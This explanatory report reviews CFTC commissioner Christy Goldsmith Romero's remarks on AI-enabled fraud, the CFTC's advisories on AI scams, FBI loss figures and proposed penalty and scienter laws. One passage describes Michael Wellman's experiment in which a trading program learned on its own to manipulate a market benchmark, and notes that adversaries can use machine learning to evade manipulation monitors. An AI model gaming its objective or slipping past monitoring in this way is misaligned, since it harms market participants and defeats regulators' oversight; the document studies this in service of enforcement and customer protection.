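# Christy Goldsmith Romero on AI-enabled fraud, deepfakes and customer protection

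## Who Goldsmith Romero is and what she said about AI and fraud

Christy Goldsmith Romero is an American lawyer and financial regulator. From March 2022 to May 2025 she was a commissioner of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of futures, swaps and other derivatives. Generative AI, which produces text, images, voices or video, spread during those years, and the CFTC warned the public about frauds connected with it. Goldsmith Romero named fraud among the technology's risks, argued for stronger enforcement, and proposed a public fraud registry and a legal category for ordinary customers.

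She said much less about deepfakes, which are synthetic or altered recordings and images that pass for real. The Technology Advisory Committee (TAC), a group of outside experts that she sponsored, covered them at greater length in a 2024 report on AI, as did CFTC staff in customer advisories, which are public warnings without legal force.

### The CFTC and the powers of one commissioner

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as the price of wheat or oil. On a panel in April 2026, Goldsmith Romero said derivatives have two uses, price discovery and hedging risk (Brookings, *The Rise of Prediction Markets*, 2026). An airline that sells Thanksgiving tickets in the spring, for instance, can use them to fix its fuel costs in advance.

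Ordinary people had little to do with these markets until cryptocurrency arrived. Bitcoin counts as a commodity, so the CFTC oversees bitcoin futures and can pursue fraud in bitcoin itself, but during Goldsmith Romero's term it did not supervise the everyday buying and selling of coins. She said in *The Future of Financial Services Regulation* (2025), her farewell talk at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, that people wrongly believe someone regulates this trading and that they often get scammed.

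The CFTC has five seats, which the president fills with the Senate's consent and which the two parties share. New rules and enforcement cases need a majority vote. The chairman runs the staff, and Goldsmith Romero never held that post. Other commissioners each have a vote, a small office and a public platform. Her speeches bound nobody else, and at Brookings she gave, "for the last time", the standard disclaimer that her views were her own. A commissioner can also lead the drafting of a rule if colleagues agree, as she did with the CFTC's first proposed rule on cyber resilience for banks and brokers. The commission approved the proposal 5–0 but had not finished the rule when she left. She therefore needed other people to act on her ideas about fraud, and some of those ideas required an act of Congress.

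She had worked on fraud for most of her career. According to the CFTC (2025), she spent six years at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator of stocks and bonds, first on its enforcement staff and then as an adviser to two of its chairs. She then spent a decade at the Treasury as Special Inspector General for the Troubled Asset Relief Program, the government's bailout of banks and other companies after the 2008 financial crisis. Her office, known as SIGTARP, conducted audits and criminal investigations. The investigations led to criminal charges against 465 defendants and prison sentences for 75 bankers and 121 people who had scammed homeowners.

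In *Modernizing Investor Protection for the Digital Age*, Goldsmith Romero (2023) described what these jobs had taught her. As a junior SEC lawyer, she would notice a share price moving without any news, get the trading records from the exchange and try to reconstruct what had happened. By 2023, she said, social media might be one of the first places to look. At SIGTARP she had seen criminal investigators rely heavily on digital information, and she wanted civil regulators to use it too, to trace funds and map connections between suspects. She said that social media meant con artists were no longer limited by geography, but that it also gave regulators written evidence of intent. Her later remarks on AI likewise describe it as useful to both fraudsters and regulators.

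### AI-themed scams and AI-enabled fraud

People use "AI fraud" for two different crimes. One is the AI-themed scam, in which a promoter uses AI as the sales pitch, for example by advertising a trading bot that supposedly guarantees profits. The scheme works whether or not the bot exists. In its 2024 report, *Responsible AI in Financial Markets*, the TAC noted that the CFTC had already warned the public about such offers, which social media often amplifies.

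In AI-enabled fraud, the criminal uses AI as a tool. A few years ago, the Hong Kong branch manager of a Japanese company got a call from a deepfake of the voice of the parent business's director. The manager recognized the voice and had emails that seemed to confirm the story, so he transferred $35 million for what he believed was an acquisition. The TAC cited this theft in a footnote. Criminals now also fake faces, live video chats, identity documents and whole trading websites, according to a CFTC staff advisory summarized by Finextra.

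A single fraud can belong to both categories. For example, a criminal could use an AI clone of a celebrity to sell a bot that doesn't exist. The distinction still matters for how victims might defend themselves. Anyone promised a guaranteed profit can reject the offer for that reason alone, without knowing anything about AI. The manager in Hong Kong had no such clue. He did some checking, but the criminals had forged what he checked.

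Goldsmith Romero did not spell out this distinction. Her phrase was "AI-enabled", and it usually came in a list.

### Her statements from July 2023 to January 2024

The earliest of these lists dates from a TAC meeting on 18 July 2023. In her *Opening Statement of Commissioner Christy Goldsmith Romero at the Technology Advisory Committee* (2023), she said it was "easy to think of AI-enabled market manipulation, fraud, and cyber-attacks". She said nothing more about fraud and moved on to bias, abuse, disinformation, privacy and job losses. She then discussed how the CFTC itself might use AI. As a "long-time enforcement attorney", she immediately thought of surveillance and data analysis, though she added that human judgment had value there too.

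On 11 September 2023 she gave the speech on modernizing investor protection to an audience of state securities regulators in San Diego. It includes her best-known line, that if government fails to keep up with technology, "it is often the most vulnerable who will suffer". She meant technology in general. On AI, she talked about responsible AI, by which she meant systems that humans can understand and audit, that use unbiased data and that minimize harm. The passages on fraud dealt with social media and her proposed registry. In discussing enforcement, she mentioned AI only as a tool regulators might use to establish who really owns an asset. Reading the speech as a warning about deepfakes would be a stretch, although the line about the vulnerable fits them.

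Two months later, on 16 November, Goldsmith Romero spoke to the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group (Goldsmith Romero, 2023, *Remarks of Commissioner Christy Goldsmith Romero*). Most of the speech concerned bank failures and the rules that followed the 2008 crisis. On AI, she said that responsible AI could include guarding against AI-enabled manipulation, fraud and cyberattacks, nearly the same list as in July. She also named fraud detection, along with healthcare and climate change, among the areas where AI might bring breakthroughs. At the end she set out her fraud registry, which she justified by the scams she had seen in cryptocurrency, and her definition of a retail customer, which she justified by the growing number of small traders she had seen there. She did not use AI to argue for either.

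The *Opening Statement of Commissioner Christy Goldsmith Romero* (2024), which she gave to the TAC on 8 January, again lists fraud detection among the promises of generative AI. She also discussed a concern raised by Michael Wellman, a University of Michigan computer scientist and TAC member, about gaps in rules that assume a human acting with intent. Two senators had introduced a bill to address such gaps at the SEC, and she said the CFTC "might need comparable authority".

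This is her closest link to a deepfake policy. Nelson (2024), in *Tech advisory committee begins to mull impact of AI*, reported that she had suggested powers like those in a bill to raise SEC penalties for violations based on deepfakes. In her prepared text, she described the bill's treatment of accountability, intent and triple damages without using the word "deepfake". She may well have had that part of the bill in mind, but Nelson's report makes her demand sound more specific than it was.

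### The committee's report of May 2024

The TAC has existed since 1999 but was dormant when Goldsmith Romero reconstituted it in September 2022. She told the state regulators that she had "stacked its membership" with technology experts, and the committee discussed AI at every meeting. On 2 May 2024, at a session titled "AI Day", it released *Responsible AI in Financial Markets*.

Thirteen members of a subcommittee wrote the report, led by Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution and Todd Smith of the National Futures Association, the industry's self-regulatory body. Their co-authors included Wellman, Francesca Rossi of IBM, the Cornell law professor Dan Awrey and Todd Conklin of the US Treasury, along with people from a crypto company, a security firm and public interest groups. Goldsmith Romero created the subcommittee and praised the report but was not an author. The report does not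 state CFTC policy, and the CFTC (2024) attached its usual notice that the views are the advisory committee's own.

The committee made five recommendations:

- The CFTC should hold a public roundtable, and its staff should ask registered firms how they use AI.
- It should consider adopting a framework for managing AI risk along the lines of the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body.
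- It should take stock of the existing rules that already cover AI and look for gaps.
- It should align its AI policies with those of other agencies, such as the SEC and the Treasury.
- It should send staff to discussions of AI at home and abroad, and seek money for technical expertise.

None of the five recommendations is specifically about fraud, because the committee was studying the use of AI by firms under CFTC oversight, such as exchanges, clearinghouses, brokers and swap dealers. The report says its authors had little direct knowledge of which firms were using AI or for what, so it made sense to start by asking. A person who runs a fake trading site from another country does not register with the CFTC and will not attend its roundtables, so carrying out all five recommendations would have little effect on the criminals behind most such schemes.

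The remarks on fraud are scattered through the rest of the 65 pages. The authors observed that AI can bring efficiency while helping "fraudsters and scammers" work at a larger scale. They mentioned plans by the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, to tackle voice fraud. They also drew on Wellman's Senate testimony, in which he argued that the fluency of chatbots allows language itself to be used to deceive consumers.

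The paper covers deepfakes in a glossary entry and a few sentences. The committee took its glossary definition from Congress's Government Accountability Office, which limits the word to recordings and pictures that seem genuine but have been altered with AI. In the main text, the committee used the word for any fake content that people make with AI and that nobody can tell from reality. The broader sense is more useful here because a criminal can now generate a face or a voice without altering a real recording. The committee also raised, without resolving, questions of civil and criminal liability for deceptive deepfakes, and said it is unclear who, if anyone, is legally responsible for misinformation that an AI system generates.

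The committee partly shared Goldsmith Romero's hopes for fraud detection, noting that AI can watch transactions in real time and flag unusual ones. But it also noted that while regulators could use machine learning to detect market manipulation, adversaries can use the same methods to escape detection. She did not raise this difficulty in her own remarks on the subject. In January, Wellman had shown the TAC how a trading strategy learned by trial and error to manipulate a market benchmark, although its designer had never told it to. His experiment concerned manipulation, not the deception of customers, so it is only indirect evidence about scams. The arms race between detection and evasion probably extends to scams, though, which makes AI detection look less like a solution than her brief mentions of it might suggest.

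In her *Opening Statement* (2024) for AI Day, Goldsmith Romero spoke about trust in US markets and the possibility that AI could undermine it, but she did not mention fraud. Another commissioner, Summer Mersinger, did. In the CFTC's *Technology Advisory Committee Meeting* (2024), the transcript of the day, Mersinger grants that new technologies create openings for fraud, but she calls "intervention before investigation" a recipe for overreach and wants rules to stay neutral between technologies. Commissioner Caroline Pham preferred to rely on existing ways of managing risk. Neither opposed Goldsmith Romero's committee, and both thanked her for it. Still, they held two of the commission's five votes, and she could not count on either for a rule aimed specifically at AI.

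### December 2024 and the farewell talk

Her one passage on deepfakes is in her *Opening Statement* (2024), which she submitted on 10 December 2024 to a different CFTC panel, the Market Risk Advisory Committee. Speaking for herself, she said that the TAC report weighs the opportunities of AI against the need to manage risk, "particularly in areas like AI-enabled market manipulation, cyber attacks, and fraud". This description is generous, since the report contains so little on fraud, but it suggests what she thought important in it.

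She then restated the committee's findings at length, including the one on deepfakes, that new concerns arise if a generative AI system invents falsehoods or if humans use AI to make fake content that is "not distinguishable from reality". She attributed the findings to the TAC report in a footnote, and the CFTC had printed almost the same sentence on deepfakes in its May press release, so the idea and most of the wording are the committee's. She endorsed the findings, writing that they "should be taken seriously", but did not go on to discuss cloned voices, impersonation or the people who lose money to them.

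Goldsmith Romero gave her farewell talk at Brookings on 27 May 2025, according to MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology. She says goodbye to the commission in the talk, so the date of 1 March 2023 on the transcript's cover is a mistake. She recalled asking her experts what the CFTC should worry about and whether it should write new rules. They told her that they did not want to "step on the evolution of AI". They said existing rules probably covered a good deal already, so the agency should build up its own knowledge and keep talking to the firms it oversees. If it wanted new requirements, they suggested it consider rules on who inside a company takes responsibility for AI, and the NIST framework.

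She said she would have liked to do "a lot more on AI". She expected the field to explode, "in a good way", while regulators kept an eye on the risks. Scams came up only in connection with cryptocurrency, and deepfakes did not come up. When the moderator asked about the biggest challenges of the next five years, she began with the growing number of retail customers. She wished she had pressed Congress harder on their legal protection, more than on any danger from AI.

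### Since leaving office

Goldsmith Romero now teaches at Georgetown University's law school and is a senior fellow of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Georgetown Law says her teaching on the future of finance covers AI. Her media appearances have been about other subjects. She spoke to CoinDesk in August 2025 about a crypto bill, to The Wall Street Journal in May 2026 about suspicious betting in Washington, and on CNN that July about betting on elections. At the Brookings panel in April 2026, she discussed prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events, and said her biggest concern had always been the manipulation of election contracts.

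Goldsmith Romero does not appear to have discussed deepfakes or impersonation at any length in a speech, interview or article, either in office or since.

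## The CFTC's customer advisories on AI scams

The CFTC published two customer advisories about AI while Goldsmith Romero was a commissioner. "AI Won't Turn Trading Bots into Money Machines" (January 2024) covers AI-themed scams, and "Criminals Increasing Use of Generative AI to Commit Fraud" (March 2025) covers AI-enabled fraud.

The agency's Office of Customer Education and Outreach wrote both advisories. According to the CFTC's public slides, *Fighting Fraud*, the office grew out of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial law after the 2008 crisis, and teaches ordinary customers to spot, avoid and report fraud. Nothing on the public record suggests that Goldsmith Romero had a part in either advisory. Neither mentions her, and the CFTC (2025) quoted only the office's director, Melanie Devoe, in its press release for the second.

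### Trading bots and Mirror Trading International

The CFTC issued its first advisory on the same day it requested public comment on AI in the markets it oversees, according to Sidley's *U.S. CFTC Seeks Public Input on Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The agency's education office warned about promoters who use claims about AI to sell trading bots, buy-and-sell signals and crypto schemes. Some claimed returns of tens of thousands of percent or a 100 percent "win" rate. The CFTC listed nine press releases as examples of recent cases. The oldest is from 2019, so promoters were using this pitch well before ChatGPT appeared.

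Its case study is Mirror Trading International, a South African company run by Cornelius Johannes Steynberg. Anyone with at least $100 in bitcoin, even with no trading experience, could join a pool in which a bot supposedly traded foreign currencies. The company promised returns of at least 10 percent a month, which compound to more than 200 percent a year. Steynberg took in nearly 30,000 bitcoins, worth about $1.7 billion, from at least 23,000 people.

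The fullest account of how Steynberg did it is the *Order for Final Judgment by Default, Permanent Injunction, Restitution, Civil Monetary Penalty* (2023) from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas. AI became part of the scheme rather late. When the company started in April 2019, at least 361 members had accounts in their own names at FXChoice, a broker in Belize. Steynberg later testified that human traders ran these accounts, made money for two months and then lost about 80 percent in June. He told members that he had a new trading system to recover their losses, but that licensing restrictions kept him from using it on individual accounts, so they would have to move their bitcoin into a common pool.

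From August 2019 he advertised an AI bot that traded at high frequency, with a "head trader" and a team behind it. The bot attracted newcomers and also gave existing members a reason to swap accounts in their own names for a pool whose incoming bitcoin he alone controlled.

Members could log in to a "back office" and watch their reported profits grow. But only 1,847 of the 29,421 bitcoins, about 6 percent, ever reached the pool's trading account. Trading in that account lost money overall, and Steynberg placed many of the trades himself from a mobile device. The statements he showed to members came from a demo account, which simulates trades without real money, and he deleted the losing trades. He ran the pool as a Ponzi scheme, using some of the new bitcoin to pay "profits" and recruitment bonuses to earlier members.

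In June 2020 some members noticed that the trades in their reports didn't match the real ones and complained to FXChoice. The broker investigated, blocked the account and in August froze the 1,280 bitcoins left in it. Steynberg told members that the pool was moving to another broker, and the scheme lasted until March 2021. The freeze did not become public until that spring.

The court counted at least 23,000 participants in the United States alone, with more elsewhere, but the advisory gives that number as the total. The $1.7 billion figure values each bitcoin at its price at the end of March 2021, about $59,000. Bitcoin was far cheaper for most of the scheme's life, so what members handed over was worth much less at the time. Steynberg never answered the lawsuit, so nobody contested the evidence against him. The company, by then in liquidation, consented to a separate order five months later.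 In the CFTC's *Federal Court Orders South African Company to Pay Over $1.7 Billion* (2023), the agency's enforcement director called the scheme "a classic form of fraud", and the agency cautioned that victims might not get their money back.

In the advisory, the CFTC told readers to research the company and the trader, run a reverse image search on key personnel, check the age of the website, get a second opinion and understand the risks and fees. Someone thinking of joining Mirror Trading would probably have found that its website was new. But an image search would have found a real man using his own name, and the advertised fees were zero. A friend's opinion might have misled them, since Mirror Trading paid its members for bringing in friends.

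The guaranteed return was a better clue, because however much AI improves, it will remain implausible that a stranger is giving away 10 percent a month to anyone with $100. The education office did point to the guarantee, but it also argued that AI can't predict the future or sudden market changes. That argument is weaker because a reader who knows how much AI has improved since 2024 may decide that the warning is out of date.

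Scammers still use this pitch. Tez Romero (2026) reported in *Fake signals, frozen accounts* that the SEC had sued over a crypto platform whose AI trading signals never existed. According to the SEC, two shell entities took $12.5 million from more than 300 investors, luring them through WhatsApp groups by impersonating advisers at Raymond James and Citadel Securities. The background check that the CFTC recommends could make such a scam more convincing, because anyone who looked up the advisers would find real people at well-known firms.

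### How AI helps a relationship investment scam

The second advisory singles out the relationship investment scam, in which an online friend or lover steers the victim to a fake investment. A month earlier, in February 2025, the CFTC's education office had explained how these scams work in *Help Warn Others About Relationship Investment Scams*. Together, the two texts show where scammers use AI.

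The scam starts with a message on a dating app or social media, or with a text that seems to have gone to the wrong number. The sender has an attractive profile, which AI can now produce quickly. The first advisory recommended a reverse image search, but this is less effective against a generated face because there is no stolen original to find.

The scammer, often abroad, then sends frequent messages. The CFTC's *Criminals Increasing Use of Generative AI to Commit Fraud* explains that AI translates them and corrects the spelling and grammar mistakes that used to arouse suspicion. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes scammers using AI to quickly generate thousands of conversations that look different to each target. Organized gangs in Southeast Asia run most of the crypto versions of this scam, using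 trafficked people as forced labor, and AI presumably lets each worker handle more victims.

A careful target will ask for proof that the friend is real. Criminals can respond with forged identity papers, forged financial documents, and AI-made photos and videos. They can also appear on a live video call, using a phone app or free software to change their facial features as they speak. This may be the most important change, since a video call used to be a sensible test.

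The friend then mentions making a lot of money in cryptocurrency, precious metals or foreign currency, and offers to help. The trading platform the friend recommends belongs to the same gang. AI improves the site's text and functions, and a chatbot can make it look legitimate or prompt visitors to click on malicious links.

AI matters less from here on. The victim buys cryptocurrency, sends it to the site and sees the balance rise, as Mirror Trading's members did in their back office. The friend encourages a small withdrawal, which goes through and builds trust. Victims make ten payments on average, each larger than the last. When they try to take out more, the site blocks the withdrawal or demands extra fees or taxes. Some then lose more money to people who fraudulently offer to recover their losses. The FBI received 10,516 complaints about these recovery scams in 2025.

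The education office took much of its material on AI from the FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024), a public notice issued that December. The FBI covered more scams, including cloned voices of relatives in distress, fake charity appeals and the use of cloned voices to get into bank accounts. Both texts list what criminals do or could do, but neither indicates how often they do it.

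### Distorted hands and other advice

The CFTC told readers to protect themselves by studying images and video for "distorted hands and other imperfections" and listening carefully to tone and word choice. The FBI had suggested the same, and added unrealistic teeth, odd jewelry, inaccurate shadows and lag. Particular AI models make these mistakes, and newer ones may not. The advisory itself contains an example of how such clues stop being useful, since bad grammar was once a way to spot a foreign scammer.

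Even banks find deepfakes difficult to detect. In an alert on deepfakes, FinCEN (2024), the Treasury's financial crimes unit, wrote that people often struggle to tell AI output from real content. Banks often discover forged identity documents only when they review an account's paperwork a second time. They can also examine a file's hidden data or run detection software. A live video check may expose an impostor, but criminals can generate responses to it, or claim technical problems and ask to switch to another channel. Someone talking to a new friend on a phone has none of these tools and much less reason to be suspicious.

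FinCEN also passed on the Department of Homeland Security's point that deepfakes don't have to be very good to work, because people are inclined to believe what they see. This undermines the advice about hands even if the flaws persist.

Ben Winters (2026) made a stronger claim in *The AI Deception Machine*, telling a Senate committee that even the leading deepfake experts can no longer distinguish AI material from reality. Winters works for the Consumer Federation of America, the group that Goldsmith Romero addressed in November 2023. His source is a New York Times profile of one expert, Hany Farid, which is suggestive but doesn't measure how often anyone gets it wrong. Still, if Farid distrusts his own eyes, it seems unwise to ask the public to rely on theirs. People who look for flaws in a scammer's video and find none may also take this as proof that the person is real, as the scammer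 intended.

The advisory's other main rule is never to send cryptocurrency or other assets to people you don't know or have met only online or over the phone. This rule works however good the fakes become. CFTC staff evidently understood this, as Devoe called refusing to pay such people "the best defense" and admitted that telling real from fake can be difficult. The advisory would have been better with this rule first and the advice about hands last or left out.

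The rule has gaps, though. By the time money comes up, the victim may have been talking to the scammer every day for weeks and no longer think of them as a stranger. Victims also think they are funding their own account on a trading platform, not sending money to the scammer. A rule against using any platform an online acquaintance recommends would fit the scam better.

The rule also doesn't help when a criminal imitates someone the victim knows, as in the Hong Kong voice-cloning case. For such cases, the FBI suggested agreeing on a secret word with family, and hanging up, looking up the number independently and calling back. Both would work even against a perfect voice clone. The CFTC kept the tip about hands but left these two out, perhaps because it was thinking mainly of online strangers.

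### What the loss figures show

People reported losses of $20.9 billion to the FBI's complaint center in 2025, 26 percent more than the year before. The FBI counted 22,364 complaints as AI-related, about 2 percent of the total, with losses of $893 million. People aged 60 or over accounted for $352 million of that.

| Type of crime, 2025 | All reported losses | Losses in AI-related complaints | Share |
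|---|---|---|---|
| All types | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4% |
| Investment | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7% |
| Business email compromise | $3.0 billion | $30 million | 1% |
| Tech and customer support | $2.1 billion | $19 million | 1% |
| Confidence and romance | $929 million | $19 million | 2% |

Business email compromise means tricking a company into paying a criminal, often with a message that seems to come from an executive. The romance figure is misleadingly small because relationship investment scams are probably counted mostly in the investment category. Crypto investment fraud alone cost $7.2 billion, and the FBI describes it in much the same terms as the CFTC uses for relationship scams.

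The true figure for AI-enabled fraud could be well above or somewhat below $893 million, and we can't tell which from the complaints. The count covers complaints "reporting AI-related information", so it may well include people who bought a fake AI trading bot from a criminal who used no AI. It also misses every victim who didn't realize that a face or a message was synthetic. The gap between $632 million and more than $8 billion in investment losses doesn't demonstrate, as the FBI argued, that many victims don't realize the extent of AI's involvement, because the gap would look the same if most of these scams used no AI. The Treasury was still using the $893 million figure in its November 2026 holiday warning, according to *Treasury Warns of Holiday Scams as AI Fraud Losses Top $893 Million* (Stone, 2026).

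The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) received 3 million fraud reports for 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion, of which $7.9 billion went to investment scams. These totals don't count AI-enabled fraud separately. They include reports from other government agencies, so adding them to the FBI's totals would count some losses twice. Many victims never report, and the FTC has estimated that fraud of all kinds may have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*.

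Winters compared AI to kerosene on a fire that was already burning, and said that losses had exploded since generative AI became widely available. The FBI totals he cited only partly support this. Reported losses rose from $3.5 billion in 2019 to $6.9 billion in 2021, $12.5 billion in 2023 and $20.9 billion in 2025. The increase since 2023 is the largest of the three in dollars but the smallest in percentage terms. AI may still be making fraud worse, but losses were rising steeply before most scammers could have used it.

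### Warnings that people will repost

Goldsmith Romero told state regulators in a September 2023 speech that social media could be a powerful platform for scam warnings, because many retail investors get their news there. She said a government account would have to be "interesting, catchy", with posts that people would watch or read and then repost, and suggested using existing staff with a talent for it. She also complained that nobody reads press releases, though she was talking about news of fraud convictions.

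The two AI advisories are short written articles, the second issued with a press release, and they aren't what Goldsmith Romero had in mind. The CFTC came closest to her idea with "Dating or Defrauding?", a social media campaign about relationship investment scams that its education office first ran in 2022, before her speech. In February 2025, according to the CFTC's *Dating or Defrauding?* (2025), 13 other organizations joined under one hashtag, and the office asked the public to share the posts and warn friends and relatives. This approach makes sense because the scam starts on social media and a friend may notice the new romance before the victim has doubts.

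The campaign grew after she left. In October 2025, regulators in 16 jurisdictions on five continents ran a coordinated effort. On 9 February 2026 (Gibson Dunn, *Derivatives, Legislative and Regulatory Weekly Update*, 2026), the CFTC announced the next round, this time with 20 American partners. Two days later IOSCO (2026), the international body of securities regulators, launched a worldwide version. The CFTC said these scams cost Americans an estimated $10 billion a year. Its new chairman, Michael Selig, named AI among the tools of foreign criminals and urged people to use US-regulated intermediaries. The listed warning signs were an online friend who can't meet in person, moves the chat to an encrypted app, claims to be or know an expert crypto trader, and offers to help with investing. This is better advice than the tip about hands, because even a perfect deepfake would not remove any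 of these signs.

It is much less clear whether such campaigns reduce losses. In the February 2025 advisory, the CFTC claimed that awareness of specific scams can cut victimization "by up to 85 percent". Its source is a 2023 article by DeLiema, Li and Mottola on the "correlates" of falling for fraud. A correlation can't show what a campaign would achieve, because people who have already heard of a scam may also be more cautious, or better informed about money, than those who haven't. The words "up to" also suggest that 85 percent is the top of a range. The campaign announcements give no figures on how many people changed their behavior.

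Complaints to the FBI about crypto investment fraud rose by 48 percent in 2025, and losses rose by 25 percent, although campaigns ran in February and October. These increases don't prove that the campaigns failed, because the campaigns also urge victims to report fraud, but they do make the 85 percent figure hard to take at face value.

There is better evidence for warning victims individually than for posting public advisories. In Operation Level Up, the FBI identifies people who are paying into crypto investment scams and tells them they are being defrauded. It had notified more than 8,000 victims, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, and the FBI estimates that this has saved them more than $500 million since 2024. The estimate depends on what people would otherwise have lost, so it deserves some caution. But agents who contact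 victims directly can warn them before they send more money, without relying on them to see a public post.

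## Her call for stronger enforcement against AI-related fraud

Goldsmith Romero's only suggestion for new legal powers over AI was tentative. In January 2024, she told the TAC that the CFTC "might need comparable authority" to what a Senate bill would give the SEC. She reasoned that anyone who brings AI into regulated finance must already obey the law, and that it is appropriate to consider closing any gaps in it. She asked a TAC subcommittee to take up the issue. Its report that May recommended looking for gaps in the CFTC's rules but did not recommend higher penalties or a new standard of intent.

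### The Warner-Kennedy bill

Senators Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, introduced the *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (U.S. Senate, 2023) on 18 December 2023. According to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2023), they presented it as a response to AI-generated content that could disrupt financial markets, and Kennedy also mentioned Americans' retirement savings. Most of the bill deals with coordination among regulators and oversight of technology suppliers, but Goldsmith Romero was interested in two short sections at the end, on penalties and state of mind.

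The maximum civil penalty for a securities law violation would triple if the violation involved "machine-manipulated media", a term that covers deepfakes and comes from an intelligence law. Goldsmith Romero called this "treble damages", but damages compensate victims, whereas SEC penalties generally go to the Treasury under the U.S. Code. Victims would therefore not have received three times their losses, and might have received nothing.

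The section on state of mind covered anyone who directly or indirectly deployed an AI model. It would have treated them as having done what the model did, with whatever intent, recklessness or negligence the violation required. They could have avoided liability if they had taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm, such as writing and enforcing suitable compliance procedures. In practice, a firm would probably have had to show that it had been careful, whereas the SEC now often has to show that someone at the firm had a guilty mind.

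Nelson described this rule as applying to violations based on deepfakes, with written procedures as the only defense. But the bill covered everything an AI model did, and it gave written procedures as just one example of reasonable steps.

ProPublica's *FAIRR Act* page lists four committee hearings, the last in June 2024, and no vote. The bill expired when that Congress ended. On 6 August 2026, Warner and Kennedy introduced a new version, the U.S. Senate's *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2026), which went to the Banking Committee.

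The senators appear to have dropped the triple penalty. The official record's list of statutes cited in the new bill doesn't include the section on SEC penalties that the old bill would have amended. The *FAIRR Act* summary by PRIA, a legislation-tracking service, doesn't mention higher penalties either. According to the summary, the bill would give the SEC 180 days to write rules requiring brokers, dealers and other firms to test, monitor and supervise their AI. It would also make clear that using AI doesn't exempt anyone from securities law.

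Other members of Congress had already taken up AI fraud by then. In June 2026 two House members released a broad draft bill that would, among other things, raise penalties for AI-enabled fraud and temporarily override state laws on AI models, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). A separate proposal, the AI Fraud Accountability Act, would prohibit the digital impersonation of an "identifiable or imaginary individual", according to a summary by the law firm Steptoe (2026). The word "imaginary" is useful because scammers who build relationships with victims to sell them fake investments may pose as people who don't exist.

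### Scienter and the AI loophole

In many fraud cases, a regulator must prove scienter, meaning that the defendant intended to deceive or was reckless about the truth. Wellman (2023), in *Written Testimony before the US Senate Committee on Banking*, explained how AI could make this harder. His group's trading program learned on its own to manipulate a benchmark. Nobody had intended it, so a law that depends on intent might not hold anyone liable. Wellman called this an "AI loophole" and said it arises because most laws assume that people make the decisions.

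He told the University of Michigan (2023) that the law needs a definition of intent that works for AI. According to Nelson, he said at the January 2024 TAC meeting that intent is hard enough to establish when the accused manipulator is human. He thought the Warner-Kennedy bill could help.

But Wellman kept this problem apart from scams. In his testimony he separated "malicious parties" who use AI to manipulate markets from systems that learn manipulation without instruction. He mentioned scams only later, as something AI is good for "in the wrong hands". Someone who clones a company director's voice to steal money plainly has intent, and the clone is good evidence of it because it has to be made deliberately, so the hard part is finding out who did it.

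The loophole therefore has little to do with the deepfakes in the CFTC's customer advisories, but it could still hurt retail customers in other ways. For example, a broker's chatbot might falsely tell people that a fund has never lost money, without any employee instructing it to or knowing that it did. The CFTC might struggle to prove scienter unless it could show that the broker had been reckless in deploying the chatbot. A rule like the one in the 2023 bill would make the broker responsible unless it had taken sensible precautions.

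The same rule might also have reached companies whose tools criminals use, because it covered "any outcome resulting from the use of such model". A company offering voice cloning online could arguably have been liable for a securities fraud that a customer committed with it. Goldsmith Romero didn't raise this possibility. Liability for toolmakers may have been the bill's most useful feature against deepfakes, because a software company, unlike most scammers, can be found and can pay. But the wording was so loose that the developer of any general-purpose model might have had to defend itself over crimes it knew nothing about.

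### What the CFTC can already do

The CFTC already had the penalty authority that Goldsmith Romero thought it might need. Under 7 U.S.C. 13a-1(d), a federal court can impose a civil penalty of up to $100,000 or triple the defendant's gain, whichever is greater, for each violation. The triple-gain limit dates from 1992. For manipulation, the fixed amount is $1 million. Adjusted for inflation, the fixed amounts are now $227,220 and $1,487,712, according to the eCFR's *Inflation-adjusted civil monetary penalties*. The court can also order restitution to victims and make the defendant give up the proceeds.

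The SEC's limit is lower. Even for serious fraud with substantial losses, the maximum penalty is the greater of a fixed sum or the gain from the fraud. Tripling it for deepfakes would have raised it roughly to the limit the CFTC has had for three decades.

Suppose a criminal uses a deepfake of a famous investor to sell a fake bitcoin fund, takes in $2 million and keeps all of it. A court finds him liable for one violation.

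| Regulator | Maximum penalty now | Maximum if Congress tripled it for deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| SEC, for an equivalent stock fraud | $2 million | $6 million |
| CFTC | $6 million | $18 million |

The CFTC could also seek $2 million in restitution, so the defendant might owe $8 million under current law or $20 million with a deepfake penalty. But if investigators can find only $300,000, the victims will get back at most 15 cents on the dollar either way.

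A deepfake penalty would make more difference when the criminal gains little. If a bank blocks the payments before any money arrives, triple the gain is zero, so the fixed amount applies. Tripling the fixed amount would raise the maximum from $227,220 to $681,660 per violation. The increase might be worth having for a fake video that does a lot of damage but earns its creator little, though that isn't the typical scam.

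Courts already impose penalties as high as triple the gain. A review of CFTC enforcement in 2025 by the law firm Paul Weiss describes a default judgment against five foreign companies and three foreign citizens who ran a binary options fraud, in which customers bet on price movements. The court ordered $112.9 million in restitution and a penalty of $338.7 million, three times as much. In another default judgment, two foreign nationals who had falsely claimed to have an automated trading program owed more than $32 million in proceeds and a $96.5 million penalty. Their head trader in Florida had to give up $289,000 and pay a penalty of $867,000, also three times as much.

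A default judgment means that the defendants did not contest the case, which makes it doubtful that they will pay. The CFTC had filed the binary options case in 2019 and the other in 2022, which also left plenty of time for money to disappear. Higher multiples would not have made payment more likely, just as they would not have helped the victims of Mirror Trading International. Two of the binary options defendants faced a more serious consequence, since criminal prosecutors had already obtained prison sentences of 20 years and five and a half years for much the same conduct.

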